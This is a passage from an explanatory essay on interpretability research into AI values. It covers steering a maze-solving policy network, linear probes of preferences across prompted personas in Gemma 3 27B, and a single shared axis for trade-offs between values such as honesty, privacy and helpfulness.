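Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues did this with a much simpler system in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), an early test of shard theory. They studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout of the maze. They found eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the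 network by changing them.

This fits shard theory's picture of a mind with several goals competing for influence, but it doesn't show that the relative weights of those goals varied. A network that gave the cheese and the corner fixed weights would also go to the cheese when it was close and to the corner when the cheese was far away. Turner and others later used similar methods on language models, adding chosen patterns to the models' activations to change the text they produced.

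In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used such methods to ask whether a model's different personas share a representation of preference. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B choose between tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and used its choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations as it read the task. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the fitted utilities.

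They trained the probe with the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant, then prompted the model to adopt six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. A probe that detected only the assistant's preferences would predict another persona's preferences no better than the assistant's own preferences do. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The model's activations had changed with the persona, and the probe's predictions partly followed that change.

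A correlation of 0.24 is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six, the probe predicted the new persona's preferences better than the preferences of the persona it was trained on did, in all 42 cases. Training on four personas instead of one also improved predictions for new personas, even with the same total number of tasks.

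The probe's coefficients define a direction in the activations. Gilg and colleagues pushed one task's activations along this direction and the other's the opposite way. With the strongest push, the model picked the favoured task about 99% of the time as the assistant and about 95% of the time on average as the other personas. The researchers could even make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction does more than make the model obey its persona prompt.

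Several other results limit what this shows:

- On a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B, a probe predicted the assistant's choices even better, but pushing along its direction hardly changed them.
- When Gilg and colleagues trained the Qwen model itself to be a sadist, instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. A similar test on eleven trained characters in Llama 3.1 8B had succeeded.
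- Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it.

Where the transfer worked, the personas seem to share part of a scale but not their values, much as two shops can use the same currency but charge different prices. The gating formula allows this, so the result is consistent with context-dependent values. It is also consistent with a model whose single aim is to play whichever persona the prompt describes.

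The results from Gilg and colleagues give less support to the idea that every persona serves one hidden agent with preferences of its own. If that agent were the assistant, the probes' errors should have leaned towards the assistant's preferences, but they leaned mostly towards those of the persona each probe was trained on. After allowing for this, the errors resembled the assistant's preferences no more than they resembled the mathematician's. A hidden preference could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

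### One loading per value

If an agent has a common scale for its values, its choices should be predictable even in conflicts nobody has observed. For example, if you know how it trades off honesty against helpfulness and privacy against helpfulness, you should be able to work out how it trades off honesty against privacy. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked for this structure in the activations of five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

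Each request in the study set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for help knocking down a wasp nest alone at night, which sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. An instruction specified which value the model should put first, and another language model judged how well the response preserved each value. The study covered sixteen pairs drawn from ten values.

For each pair of values, Che and Wu found the direction in the activations that best separated responses favouring one from responses favouring the other. They then looked for a single axis that these directions had in common, and gave each value a number on it, called a loading. The difference between two loadings describes the conflict between those values. If helpfulness has a loading of 0, privacy 0.3 and honesty 0.5, the difference between honesty and privacy is 0.2, even if the researchers never used a judgment about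 that pair.

To test the method, they left out one pair of values at a time and predicted its outcomes from the others. They measured how often the method gave a higher score to a response that favoured a given value than to one that favoured its rival. The averages for the five models ranged from 69% to 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. For conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy, accuracy was close to what they achieved by training on the pair itself.

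Che and Wu also shifted one model's activations along directions derived from other pairs of values. This moved the judged balance between the two values being tested by an average of 43 points in the intended direction, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the tested pair moved it by 59 points, and random directions by 3.

A loading is not a value weight, however. The predicted margin in a conflict between values *i* and *j* is

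(λᵢ − λⱼ) × z,

where λ is a loading and z is the position of the current activations on the shared axis, which changes with the request and the response. With the loadings above, a z of 2 favours honesty over helpfulness by 1.0 and over privacy by 0.4. A z of −2 reverses both. The loadings stay the same, but the model's priorities don't.

The gating formula allows every value to have its own gate, but Che and Wu's model is much more restrictive because one number moves all the conflicts together. In a related test on five pairs, adding a second axis barely changed accuracy. Context-dependent values could therefore be easier to predict than the gating formula alone suggests, if much of the variation comes from a single shift between doing what the user wants and protecting something else.

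The method worked less well for conflicts between protective values, such as honesty, privacy and fairness. When Che and Wu used only ten of the pairs, they predicted the conflict between honesty and privacy the wrong way round in two models. Those ten pairs linked privacy to the other values only through its conflict with autonomy, so an error in that link could reverse the prediction. Adding the other pairs helped, but in two models the direction for fairness against privacy was almost unrelated to the shared axis, and no choice of loadings on that axis can fix this.

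The test also doesn't establish the common scale that a single objective needs. Che and Wu adjusted the activations separately for each pair and instruction, then checked whether the method ranked responses within a pair correctly. They didn't test whether a margin of 0.2 between honesty and privacy means the same as a margin of 0.2 between honesty and helpfulness. Finding a common scale for the adviser's two rooms raised a similar problem.
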